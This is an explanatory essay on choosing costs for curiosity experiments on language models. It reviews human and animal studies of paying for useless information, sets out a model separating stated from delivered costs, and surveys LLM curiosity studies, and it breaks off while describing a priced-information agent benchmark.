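# What can a language model be charged for information? Choosing costs for curiosity experiments

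## Why charge for information, and what do experiments on people and animals charge?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's instructions (the prompt), any documents and the answer so far must all fit inside it.

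Psychologists can test curiosity by offering a subject useless information and seeing what the subject will give up to get it. The same test can be tried on a language model. What the subject gives up is the experiment's cost currency. For people it has been money or comfort, and for animals it has been food. The choice is much less clear for a language model, which could use up tokens or space in its context window, lose points in a game, finish its task later, or face some penalty described in the prompt. Before judging these options, it helps to know why experimenters charge for information at all, and why the costs they use work on people, rats and starlings.

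### Why free information proves little

People mostly look for information they can use. A surgeon orders a biopsy because she will decide whether to operate based on the result. On the standard economic view, information is valuable only if it is useful in this way. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise. You should pay only if you expect to make more than $100 from knowing. Information is non-instrumental if it cannot change any later choice or payoff of whoever obtains it, and on this view such information is worth nothing.

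Suppose that somebody takes such information when it is free. This tells us very little, because the standard view does not forbid it. If looking and not looking pay the same, a person who cares only about money is indifferent between them, and almost anything can tip an indifferent person: a habit of opening envelopes, a blank screen that is duller than a full one, a guess about what the experimenter would like to see. Free searching can also give an inflated idea of how much someone wants to know. *Children perform extensive information gathering when it is not costly* reports that children gather more information than they otherwise would, but only when it comes at no extra cost. (There the information did help with a decision, so it is a looser case.)

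Experimenters charge for information to break the tie between taking it and refusing it. Someone who cares only about money should now refuse every time, even if the price is a single cent, so anyone who pays must value the information at that price or more. This reasoning requires that the information be useless and that the subject know it is, and both conditions are easy to get wrong. If either fails, the subject may be paying for information because they expect to use it.

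### What people have paid

Bennett and colleagues used a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While participants waited for the result, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants could choose between two sets of cards. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. The other set looked the same, but its colours were unrelated to the result. The experimenters told participants that the computer had already fixed the outcome and that their choice of cards would not affect it. The wait was equally long for both sets, so choosing the informative cards did not bring the money sooner.

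The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and the experimenters took this only out of a win. Nobody could end up with less than zero. If *c* is the price in cents, the expected payoff is:

- without information: ½ × 20 = 10 cents
- with information: ½ × (20 − *c*) = 10 − *c*/2 cents

At the top price, then, buying the news meant expecting 7.5 cents where 10 were on offer.

In the first experiment, with 40 participants, people chose the informative cards on 44 percent of trials across all prices. They chose them well over half the time when the cards were free, and less often at each step up in price. They gave up 2.87 percent of the money they could have won. A participant who bought the information every time would have given up 11.25 percent (an average price of 2.25 cents out of each 20-cent win), so people bought selectively. The second experiment, with 40 new participants, gave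 nearly the same figures, 43 percent and 2.75 percent. It also varied how fast the cards turned over. People wanted the information somewhat more when it came faster, but speed mattered far less than price.

In the paid conditions, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people bought information more often than never, and a bored participant who sometimes hits the wrong key would pass that test. Their comparison of two mathematical models of the choices is better evidence, since both models allow for random slips. In one model, people care only about expected money. In the other, they also incur a penalty for every stretch of time they spend not knowing, and the size of the penalty differs from person to person. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a correction for its extra parameter, and it still fitted better overall when the researchers excluded all the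 trials with free information. People also did not buy less as the session went on, although we would expect a decline if they had bought early information only to learn how the task worked.

Some people will pay for information even when it isn't early news. In *Real or bogus*, a set of economic experiments on who falls for phishing, 55 percent of the subjects were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their payoff.

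These sums are small, though. In Bennett's first experiment, lottery winnings averaged 9.10 Australian dollars, so participants typically gave up around a quarter of a dollar over an hour. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticize the earlier lottery studies, including their own, because losing a few cents may not be unpleasant enough. In their new study, participants therefore had to accept pain to get information.

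Their 40 participants wore a heat probe on the left forearm. Before the task, the experimenters raised the temperature degree by degree and had each person rate the pain from 0 to 20, to find the temperatures that person would rate 5 (low), 10 (moderate) and 15 (high). These averaged about 38, 42 and 46 °C. In each of 96 trials, the participant then saw the two amounts they could win on a coin flip, but not which colour of the coin went with which amount. Participants who accepted the heat were told which was which. Those who refused saw the coin land on red or blue but never learned how much they had won, though the winnings still counted towards their total. Refusing didn't save time, because everyone had to wait the same five seconds.

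People accepted even the high pain in nearly half of the trials. They accepted it less often as the heat went up, and more often when the average prize was larger or the two prizes were further apart. Someone who only wanted to win points and avoid pain would refuse every time, regardless of the heat or the prizes.

Participants were told that their points would convert into as much as 10 dollars, but Bode and colleagues ended up paying everybody the full 10 for reasons of equity. The heat was therefore real, but the points didn't affect anyone's pay. The size of the prizes still influenced people's choices, presumably because they believed the instructions or because people just like points. These explanations will be harder to separate with a language model, which has little to go on besides its instructions.

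Small children also give up rewards for information. *The Cost of Curiosity* (2026) describes 226 children aged 3 to 6, in the United States and Turkey, who earned rewards and could then trade some of them to learn something new. They did not know what they would learn, and it offered them no benefit, either then or later. Of these children, 87 percent gave up rewards, but most gave up only the smallest amount possible, and hardly any gave up a lot. Boys traded more than girls, and American children more than Turkish ones.

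All of these subjects actually lost something, whereas in a survey, which is easier to run, people only say what they would pay. Bennett and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which people said they would pay for useless information, but they give it little weight because people often choose differently when the stakes are hypothetical.

### What animals have paid, and the conditioning objection

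The animal work is older, and in some of it the animals make very large sacrifices for information. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that started it, by the psychologist Wyckoff. Pigeons could peck at a white key. During some periods pecking brought food every 30 seconds and during others it brought none, and the bird could not see which kind of period it was in. Stepping on a pedal only changed the key's color, to red in the good periods and green in the bad ones. The pigeons quickly learned to press it.

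Pressing a pedal takes a pigeon almost no effort, so later experimenters designed choices in which getting information meant getting less food on average. In the usual version, a hungry animal picks one of two options and then waits ten seconds. The informative option gives food only, say, 20 percent of the time, but a coloured light shows right away whether food is coming. The other option gives food 50 percent of the time, but its lights don't indicate whether food is coming. According to *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, pigeons, starlings, rats, rhesus macaques and human gamblers have all preferred the informative option under some conditions.

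Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, ran this experiment with starlings. Six birds chose the informative option 99.9 percent of the time, and so gave up 60 percent of the food they could have had. The researchers then lowered that option's chance of giving food. The birds still chose it at 15 percent and at 10 percent, where they lost four-fifths of the available food. Their choices became erratic at 5 percent, and they switched only when the option never gave food. When they could choose between the lights directly, they preferred the one that signalled food to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the one that signalled no food, so they were not confused about what the lights meant.

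Starlings may prefer the informative option without valuing information for its own sake. This is an old objection, which Ajuwon and colleagues call the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis. If a clicker sounds every time a dog gets a treat, the dog will soon work to hear the clicker. In the same way, a light that always comes before food may become attractive in itself, and the bird may pick the informative option because it sometimes turns on that light. The bad-news light should put the bird off, but if the good light attracts more strongly than the bad light repels, the bird will still prefer the informative option. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* notes that most accounts of the effect give this kind of explanation and suppose that the animal simply ignores the bad news.

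Experimenters can test this by removing one of the signals. If animals want information, they should respond even when the only signal is bad news, because they can infer from its absence that food is coming. If they respond because they like the light that signals food, they should stop when that light is removed. Early experiments with pigeons supported the conditioning explanation, because the birds would not keep responding for the bad-news signal alone.

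Later results are more mixed. When Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the good-news light, their starlings at first preferred the option with more food, but after some sessions they switched to the informative one and ended up choosing it 98 percent of the time. Ajuwon and colleagues tested 24 rats in three groups of eight, using sounds instead of lights and making food equally likely on both sides. By the end, the rats chose the informative option 99.8 percent of the time with both sounds, 98.8 percent with only the good-news sound and 90 percent with only the bad-news sound. That last preference is hard to explain with the simplest conditioning account. However, the rats without a good-news sound took longer to develop their preference, which is hard to explain with a pure desire for information, because both sounds remove exactly the same amount of uncertainty. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude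 that neither hypothesis in its original form explains all the results. A silence that always ends in food also seems to be a signal of a kind. The rats certainly treated it as one, since they poked their noses into the food tray more during that silence than during the bad-news sound.

Vasconcelos and colleagues prefer a third explanation, from foraging. In the wild, a predator that learns its prey will get away stops chasing and does something else, so bad news saves time. Let *p* be the chance of a catch, *t* the time a chase takes and *h* the time needed to eat, and ignore the time between chases (the authors argue that animals do ignore it when they compare options). Then the food per unit of time is:

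- without early news: *p* / (*t* + *ph*), because the predator spends *t* on every chase
- with early news: *p* / (*pt* + *ph*) = 1 / (*t* + *h*), because it spends *t* only on the chases that succeed

The second line does not contain *p*, so a starling whose instincts follow this rule will prefer the informative option whatever its chance of reward, which is close to what the birds did. The rule is mistaken in the laboratory because the bird cannot leave during the ten-second wait. The theory also predicts that information is worthless if it comes too late to save any time. When the researchers moved the lights to the end of the wait, the birds' preference for the informative option almost disappeared.

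Which of these is right doesn't matter much here. The starlings gave up a lot of something they obviously needed, and experts still disagree about whether they did so to get information. Accepting a high cost shows that a subject isn't indifferent, but not what it wants in return.

### Knowing, relief and pleasant news

The same gap exists for people. Bennett and colleagues explain their results by a dislike of uncertainty, but they admit that an appetite for information would predict the same choices, because rewriting the penalty for not knowing as a bonus for knowing gives equivalent equations. Bode and colleagues likewise suggest that their participants may have traded the unpleasantness of the heat against that of waiting without knowing. Whether relief from uncertainty counts as curiosity is partly a matter of definition, and it does not seem like a big problem for the idea that people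 value information for itself.

Anticipatory pleasure is a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps people pay for early news because learning now that they have won lets them enjoy it while they wait. In that case they want the pleasant feeling, and the knowledge is only a means to it.

Experimenters can separate these motives by paying people the sum of two lottery prizes and letting them look at only one in advance. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the other prize, so someone who wants to know their total as exactly as possible should always look at the prize with the wider spread, whatever its average. People do lean towards the wider spread, but most also lean towards the prize with the higher average, which is more fun to hear about but no more informative about the total. When the prizes are losses, people tend to look at the one with the smaller average loss. The motives also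 differ a lot from person to person, and some people are interested almost only in the uncertainty. People will give up points to look, but only a few.

The heat experiment contains a hint of the same thing, because people accepted more pain when the average prize was higher. Bode and colleagues doubt that savouring explains their results. Nobody could lose in their lottery, and half of the time people would learn that they had won the smaller prize, so it is hard to see why they would accept painful heat on the arm for the prospect of learning about a few extra points. Bode and colleagues think that bigger prizes may just make the uncertainty matter more. That seems plausible to me, but their experiment did not test it directly.

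### Why these prices work

Experimental economists have thought carefully about what makes a laboratory reward matter to subjects. To test a theory of markets, they need to know how much each buyer values the good, but people's tastes are private. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, named the solution induced value theory. His premise was that economists can learn about the economy at large from the decisions of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory. The experimenter supplies the motivation by paying them. If the experimenter gives someone a worthless card and promises to buy it back for three dollars, that person now values the card at three dollars, whatever their tastes are.

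This works only under certain conditions, which Smith listed in a later paper, in 1982. Three matter here. First, people must always prefer more of the reward to less, all else being equal. Second, the amount they get must depend on what they do, and they must understand how. A fee for showing up fails this condition because it is the same whatever they choose. Third, the reward must be large enough to outweigh the other things people care about during an experiment, such as boredom or the effort of thinking.

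The curiosity experiments meet the first two conditions well. Almost everyone prefers 20 cents to 15, and participants in Bennett's task lost the 5 cents only if they chose the informative cards and won. Pain works the same way, except that people want less of it. Bode and colleagues set the heat separately for each person, since 46 °C may not hurt everyone equally. To make sure their starlings wanted food, Vasconcelos and colleagues kept them at about 90 percent of the weight they would reach with unlimited food. Ajuwon and colleagues kept their rats hungry as well.

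The third condition applies differently to experiments on curiosity than to experiments on markets. Smith wanted the reward to outweigh every other motive, but in a curiosity experiment the wish to know must outweigh the reward at least some of the time. The price therefore has to be high enough to outweigh boredom, carelessness and the wish to please the experimenter, but low enough that curiosity can still win. It is not obvious that 1 cent is high enough, so it is useful that demand fell as the price rose in both the money and the pain experiments. If people had bought just as much at 5 cents as at 1, the natural conclusion would have been that they did not care about the cents, and their payments would not have shown how much they wanted the information.

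These experiments relied on needs and aversions that their subjects already had. People came in with things to buy, heat already hurt, and withholding food was enough to make the starlings hungry. Smith's conditions describe how to connect a reward to a choice, but they assume that the subject already wants something. A language model has no body that can go hungry or be hurt by heat, and it has nothing to buy with 20 cents. Training may have given it something that serves the same purpose, but nobody yet knows what, if anything, a model has that an experimenter could take away in exchange for information.

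## What separates a model that registers a loss from one that follows the wording?

Suppose a language model is playing a text game and has 20 points. It can give up 5 of them to learn what is in a sealed box, and the prompt makes clear that the contents won't affect the rest of the game. The model refuses. If a person refused, we would guess that they wanted to keep the points. A model could refuse for at least five reasons, some of which have little to do with losing anything.

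### Five reasons to refuse

A model told to spend as little as possible may refuse to buy information simply because it is following the instruction, not because it registers a loss. It would avoid words containing the letter *e* just as readily if asked.

The model may also be imitating how a person would play. It learned to write by predicting human text, in which sensible players don't spend a quarter of their points on nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that a model can appear to dislike losses because it has just read about people who do. They told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin flips that could win them $6 or lose them an amount that varied. In one version, most people turned down a flip that would win $6 or lose $5. In the other, most people accepted even a flip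 that would win or lose $6. The models then chose whether to accept the same flips. Qwen weighed losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after the first version and 0.94 times as heavily after the second. GPT-4o moved in the same direction, though less. An invented experiment with 43 people influenced the models about as much as one with 10,583.

A model may instead be protecting a goal that the prompt gave it. Suppose the exit from the game costs 18 points, and buying the box would leave the model with only 15. The model refuses to buy the box, even though nobody told it to avoid it. If it values the points as a means of getting out, it should spend them freely once it is through the exit.

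Training can also give a model habits that it follows without an instruction or a goal. If training rewarded the model for high scores in thousands of games, it may hold on to points in any game, even when they have no effect.

The last possibility is that the model has an internal valuation. On this account, something in its computations works as a common measure of how good outcomes are, and the model refuses to give up 5 points because doing so lowers that measure. A common measure should affect more than one kind of behavior. For instance, a model that values an outcome should choose it over others and also work harder to bring it about.

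Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this second effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a pretend competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

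Other changes to the prompt did affect the writing. Entries written after an explicit call for effort won 76.8 percent of the time against entries written without one. When the prompt called the model "world-class", its entries won 61.2 percent of the time against entries written when the prompt called it "skilled". When winning would fund something harmful, which training probably taught the models to avoid, their entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

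Instructions, roles and probably training habits all changed the models' work, but the models' own rankings of the outcomes did not. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence of an internal valuation. The models may still value something, because these outcomes mostly concerned strangers and took nothing away from the model, and a model might write equally well whatever the prize.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. Behaviour alone can mislead, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. In a cost experiment, researchers could look for an internal signal that falls when the model loses points, whatever the prompt calls them. They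 would also have to alter the signal and see whether the model's choices change, because a model can represent a number without using it.

None of the five explanations settles whether the model feels a loss. A chess program has an internal valuation in this sense, because its score for the position drops when it loses its queen and it picks moves that prevent this, but few people think the program minds. For an experiment on curiosity, it is enough to show that the model registers the cost, meaning that its behaviour changes because of what it gives up, and still does so when the cost is described differently. Protecting a goal counts as registering a cost, even if the model would drop the points as soon as the goal was safe. Obeying an instruction to be thrifty does not count, because the model is following the wording and would go on obeying even if the points were never taken.

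### A simple model of the choice

The stated cost is the one the prompt describes, and the delivered cost is the one the experiment imposes. These were the same in the lottery run by Bennett and colleagues, but they can easily differ with a language model. A prompt can describe a cost that is never imposed, or the balance can fall without warning.

Let *P* be the probability that the model buys the information. Then:

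log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *V* − *s* × (stated cost) − *d* × (delivered cost)

The left side is the log-odds of buying. It is zero when the model buys half the time, positive when it buys more often and negative when less often. The constant *a* covers the model's general tendency to accept or refuse such offers, such as a habit of saying yes. *V* is the value of the information to the model.

The weight *s* measures how much each point of stated cost lowers the model's odds of buying, and *d* does the same for each point of delivered cost. If *s* is 0.2, each extra point of stated cost multiplies the odds by about 0.82, even if nobody deducts the point. The weight *d* is zero for a model that only follows the wording and positive for one that registers the cost. A model that registers the cost probably has a positive *s* too, because a stated cost usually predicts a delivered one.

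If the experimenter always delivers exactly the cost the prompt announces, both costs equal some *c*, and the right side becomes *a* + *V* − (*s* + *d*)*c*. The experimenter can then estimate only the sum of the two weights, so a model that responds only to the words looks the same as one that responds only to the loss. The switch point, where the model buys half the time, is (*a* + *V*) / (*s* + *d*), which also depends only on that sum. To estimate *s* and *d* separately, the experimenter has to vary the two costs independently. They also need a box with the same costs that the model knows is empty, which sets *V* to zero and shows how much of the buying comes from *a*.

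The equation is what economists call a random utility model. Each option has a value plus some random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. With the usual assumption about the shape of the noise, the log-odds equal the difference in value divided by the size of the noise. A large weight can therefore mean that the language model strongly dislikes the cost or just that it answers very consistently. If it gives the same answer every time, the weights cannot be estimated at all. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had this problem with Google's Gemma 3 in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper that uses another random utility model. Gemma 3 made the same choice every time in one of their games.

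A language model computes its answer from the text in its context window and from internal settings fixed in training. If the experimenter delivers a cost by deducting 5 points in a private spreadsheet, no model could respond to it, and we would learn nothing from finding that *d* is zero. An unstated cost can affect a choice only if its consequences appear in the context or appeared in training. Within the context, the model might see its balance fall or find it too low to buy something.

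*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests a related contrast by giving 20 models gambles either as explicit descriptions or as simulated histories of past payoffs. A history is still text, so on its own it is also a kind of description. A delivered cost should also change what the model can do later.

### Where the explanations differ

An experimenter can make four changes to the game to distinguish a model that registers a loss from one that follows the wording. The predictions below assume that the model makes several purchases in one conversation and can see its balance.

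| Why the model refuses | Rename the currency | State the cost but don't deliver it | Deliver the cost but don't state it | Make leftover points useful in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | No change if the instruction still applies | Keeps refusing | Keeps buying, unless the instruction covers unannounced losses | No change |
| Typical character | Depends on what the new name suggests | Keeps refusing while the story calls for it | Keeps buying, unless the story draws attention to the loss | Refuses more if such a character would save |
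| Goal from the prompt | No change if the new currency serves the goal equally well | Starts buying when the balance doesn't fall | Stops buying when the balance falls | Refuses more if the task serves the goal |
| Habit from training | Refuses less if the new name is unfamiliar | Keeps refusing | Keeps buying, unless training included such losses | No change |
| Internal valuation | No change once the model understands the new name | Starts buying when the balance doesn't fall | Stops buying when the balance falls | Refuses more, but may also save useless points |

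Renaming is the easiest change to make, and models have often failed this kind of test. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth the same but that people preferred one. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that would pay 10 units of either. When following the crowd did not lower the expected payoff, the models took the sure amount only in the popular currency in 37.5 percent of runs. When following the crowd halved the expected payoff, they still did so in 17 percent. The effect was about as large when the evidence of popularity was worthless, such as people having preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas.

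Translating the prompt is an even clearer case of renaming, because the currency stays the same. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience. Mistral's open model Mixtral settled for between €1 and €10 with the original prompt, but refused anything under €1,000 when the prompt was in Dutch or Chinese.

An experiment that states a cost without charging it has to run longer, because the model's first choice reveals very little. The model can't know that the price is fake, and a sensible person would refuse too. The informative choices come after the model has bought something and seen that its balance hasn't changed, but many experiments stop before this point. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wording about losing money raised a small Mistral model's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 89 but did not significantly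 change its performance. *Artificial Effort* (2026) also offers models pay that never arrives, and separately varies whether they are told to imitate a human, which helps distinguish a response to money from a response to a role.

Imposing a cost without stating it is the most direct test of *d*. But stating the cost in the comparison version adds a sentence to the prompt, and that alone might change behaviour. The unannounced version should therefore contain a placebo, a neutral sentence of the same length. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* that telling coding agents about an enforced limit improved their success no more than a placebo sentence did.

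Making the points useful in a later task separates a cost that matters to the model from one that only sounds bad. The later task needs a binding budget, one low enough that spending on the box prevents spending on something else. If the model has 1,000 points and can never use more than 50, the box costs it nothing in practice. A second test lets the points expire and sets no goal in the prompt. A model that was protecting a goal should then buy freely, while one that treats points as valuable in themselves should still hesitate. A model with a habit of hoarding should hesitate too, but it would also hesitate when the experimenter states costs and never delivers them.

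Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out. A model that plays a character well enough will notice a falling balance and save for later, because the character would. However, a model that tracks every real loss and ignores every fake one meets the definition of registering a cost, even if it is role-playing. Any remaining disagreement is about what happens inside the model, and observing more of its choices won't resolve it.

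### Changing only the description

Cook and colleagues show how much a description alone can affect a model's choices. They had open models play the dictator game, in which one player decides what share of a pot to offer another. In their version, a player whose offer is rejected keeps the whole pot, so offering nothing always pays best. Most models still tended to offer close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

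The researchers then disguised the game. In one version, a traveller has come back from Japan with leftover yen. He can change them at full value or offer them to an acquaintance at a discount. The discount corresponds to the share offered in the original game, and the traveller's best choice is again zero. In both this prompt and one version of the original game, the model has to give advice, so the comparison is fair. By the paper's estimates, the average offer by OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) fell from 53 to 39 percent. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning fell from 30 to 16 percent, while the ordinary Phi 4 stayed just above half. In another version, about a currency trader dealing with an institution, Meta's Llama 4 models offered nothing.

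No money changed hands in any version, so the delivered cost was always zero. Since the stated payoffs to the player making the offer also had the same structure, the description must have changed the choices.

It is less clear which part of the description mattered. Cook and colleagues think the disguises work partly by leading models away from what they know about famous experiments. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent in the original game by noting that offers around 40 to 50 percent are "commonly accepted", which is a fact about a different game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The researchers point out that the disguises also make the other player more distant, although replacing the acquaintance with a best friend made no clear difference. The disguises also change who owns the money. The pot "must be divided between us", while the yen already belong to the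 traveller. Many people would see a reason to share only in the first case, even if the sums were identical.

Another result from Cook and colleagues has a similar problem. Llama 4 Scout and two Mistral models recommended offers near zero when advising "Player A", but offered close to half when told they were Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute this difference to framing and role. But only the advice prompt included a reminder that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the models may have been responding to that stated goal.

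The researchers found their disguises by trial and error, so ordinary rewording might have less effect. Most of their models were also fairly small, and newer ones can be much harder to sway. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (an invented currency) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They reworded the offer in 37 ways and added 31 sentences that should not have mattered. With the most extreme fifth of the versions excluded, the sure amount that GPT-5.6 Sol treated as equal to the gamble did not change, while for Claude Opus 5 it varied by about 0.9 tokens. The choices of many of the newest models also depended surprisingly little on the kind of reward, as they treated game tokens, money and computer chips as plain numbers.

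Such models would easily pass a renaming test, but they might do so by calculating the expected amount and ignoring what the amount is for. The test checks only whether a model's choices stay the same when the cost is renamed. If the cost works, those choices should also change when its consequences change.

### Money works through meaning too

People also respond to money because of what it means. A banknote is a piece of paper, and the prices in Bennett's lottery were numbers on a screen until the session ended. How a choice is described also affects people. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people are strongly loss-averse when a choice is framed as giving up a sure thing for a gamble. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which greater social distance made people less generous. If disguising a dictator game also changes how people play, and nobody concludes that dollars are unreal to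 them, it seems unfair to conclude the same about a model.

This reply refutes the claim that a cost must be unreal if its description affects choices. It also shows that we shouldn't expect a model's choices to stay exactly the same when the description changes. A person who learns that something costs 5 "zorbs" will spend them carelessly until somebody explains that 5 zorbs buy lunch, so a fair renaming test has to include an explanation of what the new currency does. It should also compare how much the model's choices change with how much people's choices change when they read the same two descriptions.

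The reply does not show that the model's cost is real. We trust money as a price for people because they also respond to what money does. Someone who discovers that a banknote is counterfeit stops accepting it, even though it looks the same. In the equation, the reply explains why *s* can be large for both people and models, but it does not address *d*, and the case for money depends on *d*.

Stated stakes alone can also influence people, as the points did in the heat experiment by Bode and colleagues. This is a reason to be careful when using stated stakes with people, but it doesn't strengthen the case for using stated costs with models.

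Nobody had described the food to the starlings that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested, so *s* could not have affected what the birds gave up. A language model can't take quite the same test, because everything reaches it as text. An experimenter can come close by letting a balance run down unannounced and watching whether the model stops buying.

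## What have tests of curiosity in language models charged so far?

Most tests of curiosity in language models have charged nothing. In these tests, researchers gave models questionnaires, graded the questions they asked or let them choose what to learn. The others either gave a vague warning about a bonus or charged for information that the model needed for its task. None of these studies has charged a model for useless information from a binding budget, as Bennett and colleagues did with people.

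### Questions and questionnaires

Some researchers look for curiosity in the questions that models ask. *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?* (2024) prompted models to write curious questions about statements from various subjects, and found that they were good at writing relevant and coherent ones. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared models with people who posted on Yahoo! Answers, and found that models express curiosity more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorts the questions that models ask in conversations with people to separate the curious ones from the rest.

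All three studies measure how curious a model sounds. The only cost of asking is the words in the question, and the model may ask simply because it learned in training that good assistants show interest.

*Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined a questionnaire with tasks from psychology experiments. The questionnaire has 24 statements, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", which people rate from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 7 (completely describes me). Nine models each completed it ten times. On enjoyment of learning new things, the models averaged between 5.03 and 7.00, while people in an earlier study averaged 5.03. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave itself the top mark every time. The models scored lower than people on coping with the stress of new situations (3.45 to 4.40, against 5.36) and on thrill seeking (1.58 to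 4.71, against 4.93).

A model gives up nothing by saying on a questionnaire that it loves learning. The models' answers were also sometimes inconsistent. Wang and colleagues calculated how well each model's ratings of related statements agreed, on a scale where people scored above 0.8 for every trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. They therefore gave the models three tasks as well as the questionnaire.

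Two of the tasks charged nothing for information. In the first, the model had to imagine being in a submarine with two windows. Through one window it might see any of, say, three kinds of fish, and through the other any of six. People chose the less predictable window more often than any of the models did, and one model, InternLM, hardly ever chose it. In the second, the model chatted for ten rounds with a stranger, played by another language model, and the researchers counted its questions. On this task the models were roughly as curious as people.

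Wang and colleagues conclude that models show a stronger desire for knowledge than people do but choose cautiously under uncertainty. The submarine game is weak evidence of caution, because the model sees one fish whichever window it opens and an unexpected fish does it no harm. The game comes from research on children, who saw pictures of the fish. A model reads lists of fish instead, and may choose the shorter list just because it seems a more sensible answer.

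### A bonus with no amount

The third task did charge for information. The model saw a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing, and the prompt asked it to complete the word "to earn a bonus". If it got the word wrong, the experimenters told it only that its answer might be wrong. They then asked whether it needed to check the correct answer, adding that it would lose part of its bonus if it did. Across 60 words with ten attempts at each, the models asked to see the answer 70 to 80 percent of the time. People did so 37.8 percent of the time.

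Models in this study paid twice as often as people to learn something they could no longer use, but the prompt doesn't specify how large the bonus is, how much of it the model would lose or what it is for. The model also had nothing to spend it on. This is a stated cost of unknown size, and nothing in the study shows that the model could notice the loss.

Wang and colleagues also tested only one price and did not run a free version, so we can't tell how much the warning about the bonus affected the models. They looked 75 percent of the time with the warning, but without it they might have looked just as often or every time. Wang and colleagues also do not state whether the human comparison group faced the same deduction.

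The four permitted replies are a bigger problem. Two of them ask for the answer. The other two decline it, and both give a reason: in one the model says that it may know the answer, and in the other that it does know. No reply means "I don't know, but I would rather keep the bonus". An honest model that is unsure of the word therefore has little choice but to ask, however much it cares about the bonus and however little it cares about the word. (An example elsewhere in the paper shows a model replying that it doesn't care, but the prompt doesn't offer this reply.)

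The information may not even have been useless to the model. It came too late to help with the word, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. The model was asked whether it needed to *check* its answer, which could reasonably imply that it would have a chance to correct it and perhaps earn the bonus.

### Choosing what to learn

A model can also show curiosity by what it chooses to practise. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the player brews potions by picking ingredients in the right order. The player has to find the recipes for six potions, some with two ingredients and some with four, by trial and error. After some practice, the player has 144 turns and chooses which potion to attempt on each turn. A wrong recipe leaves the flask empty. The player then takes a surprise test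 on all the potions.

The 175 players did not know about the test and got no extra pay for learning recipes, so they probably tried to learn mostly for their own satisfaction. They succeeded on 40 percent of their turns and on 64 percent of the test questions about the same potions. They tended to work out one recipe after another and then go through the potions again, as if rehearsing.

Five models each played 50 times. GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had more successes than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Most models repeated potions more than people did and preferred the easy ones. Three of the five also tended to pick the first potion on the list, which people did not do.

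No choice in this game had an explicit cost. The closest thing to one was the risk of ending a turn with an empty flask, because an unsolved potion will probably fail, while a solved one will succeed. People accepted many empty flasks in return for knowledge and GPT-5 did not, but this shows that GPT-5 was avoiding a cost only if success is worth something to it. A model would play the same way if it repeated itself because training had rewarded correct answers, or if it just copied its last successful turn. The study compares models with people, and to learn about the effect of cost it would have to vary how much a failure costs.

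To test whether the wording mattered, Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then replaced everything in the game with invented words. The models played much as before, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned more with the acrobatics. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to act like the student participants also made little difference. Letting the models reason step by step had somewhat more effect, and partly closed the gap between the game and the test for GPT-5 and Qwen.

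### Information at posted prices

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on information and tests agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a search engine. Each agent gets a question, a budget and a price list in invented units. Searching the local documents costs 18 units, reading one of them costs 22 and a wider web search costs 70. A deep research tool, which carries out a long investigation by itself, costs 260, and asking a human costs 520.

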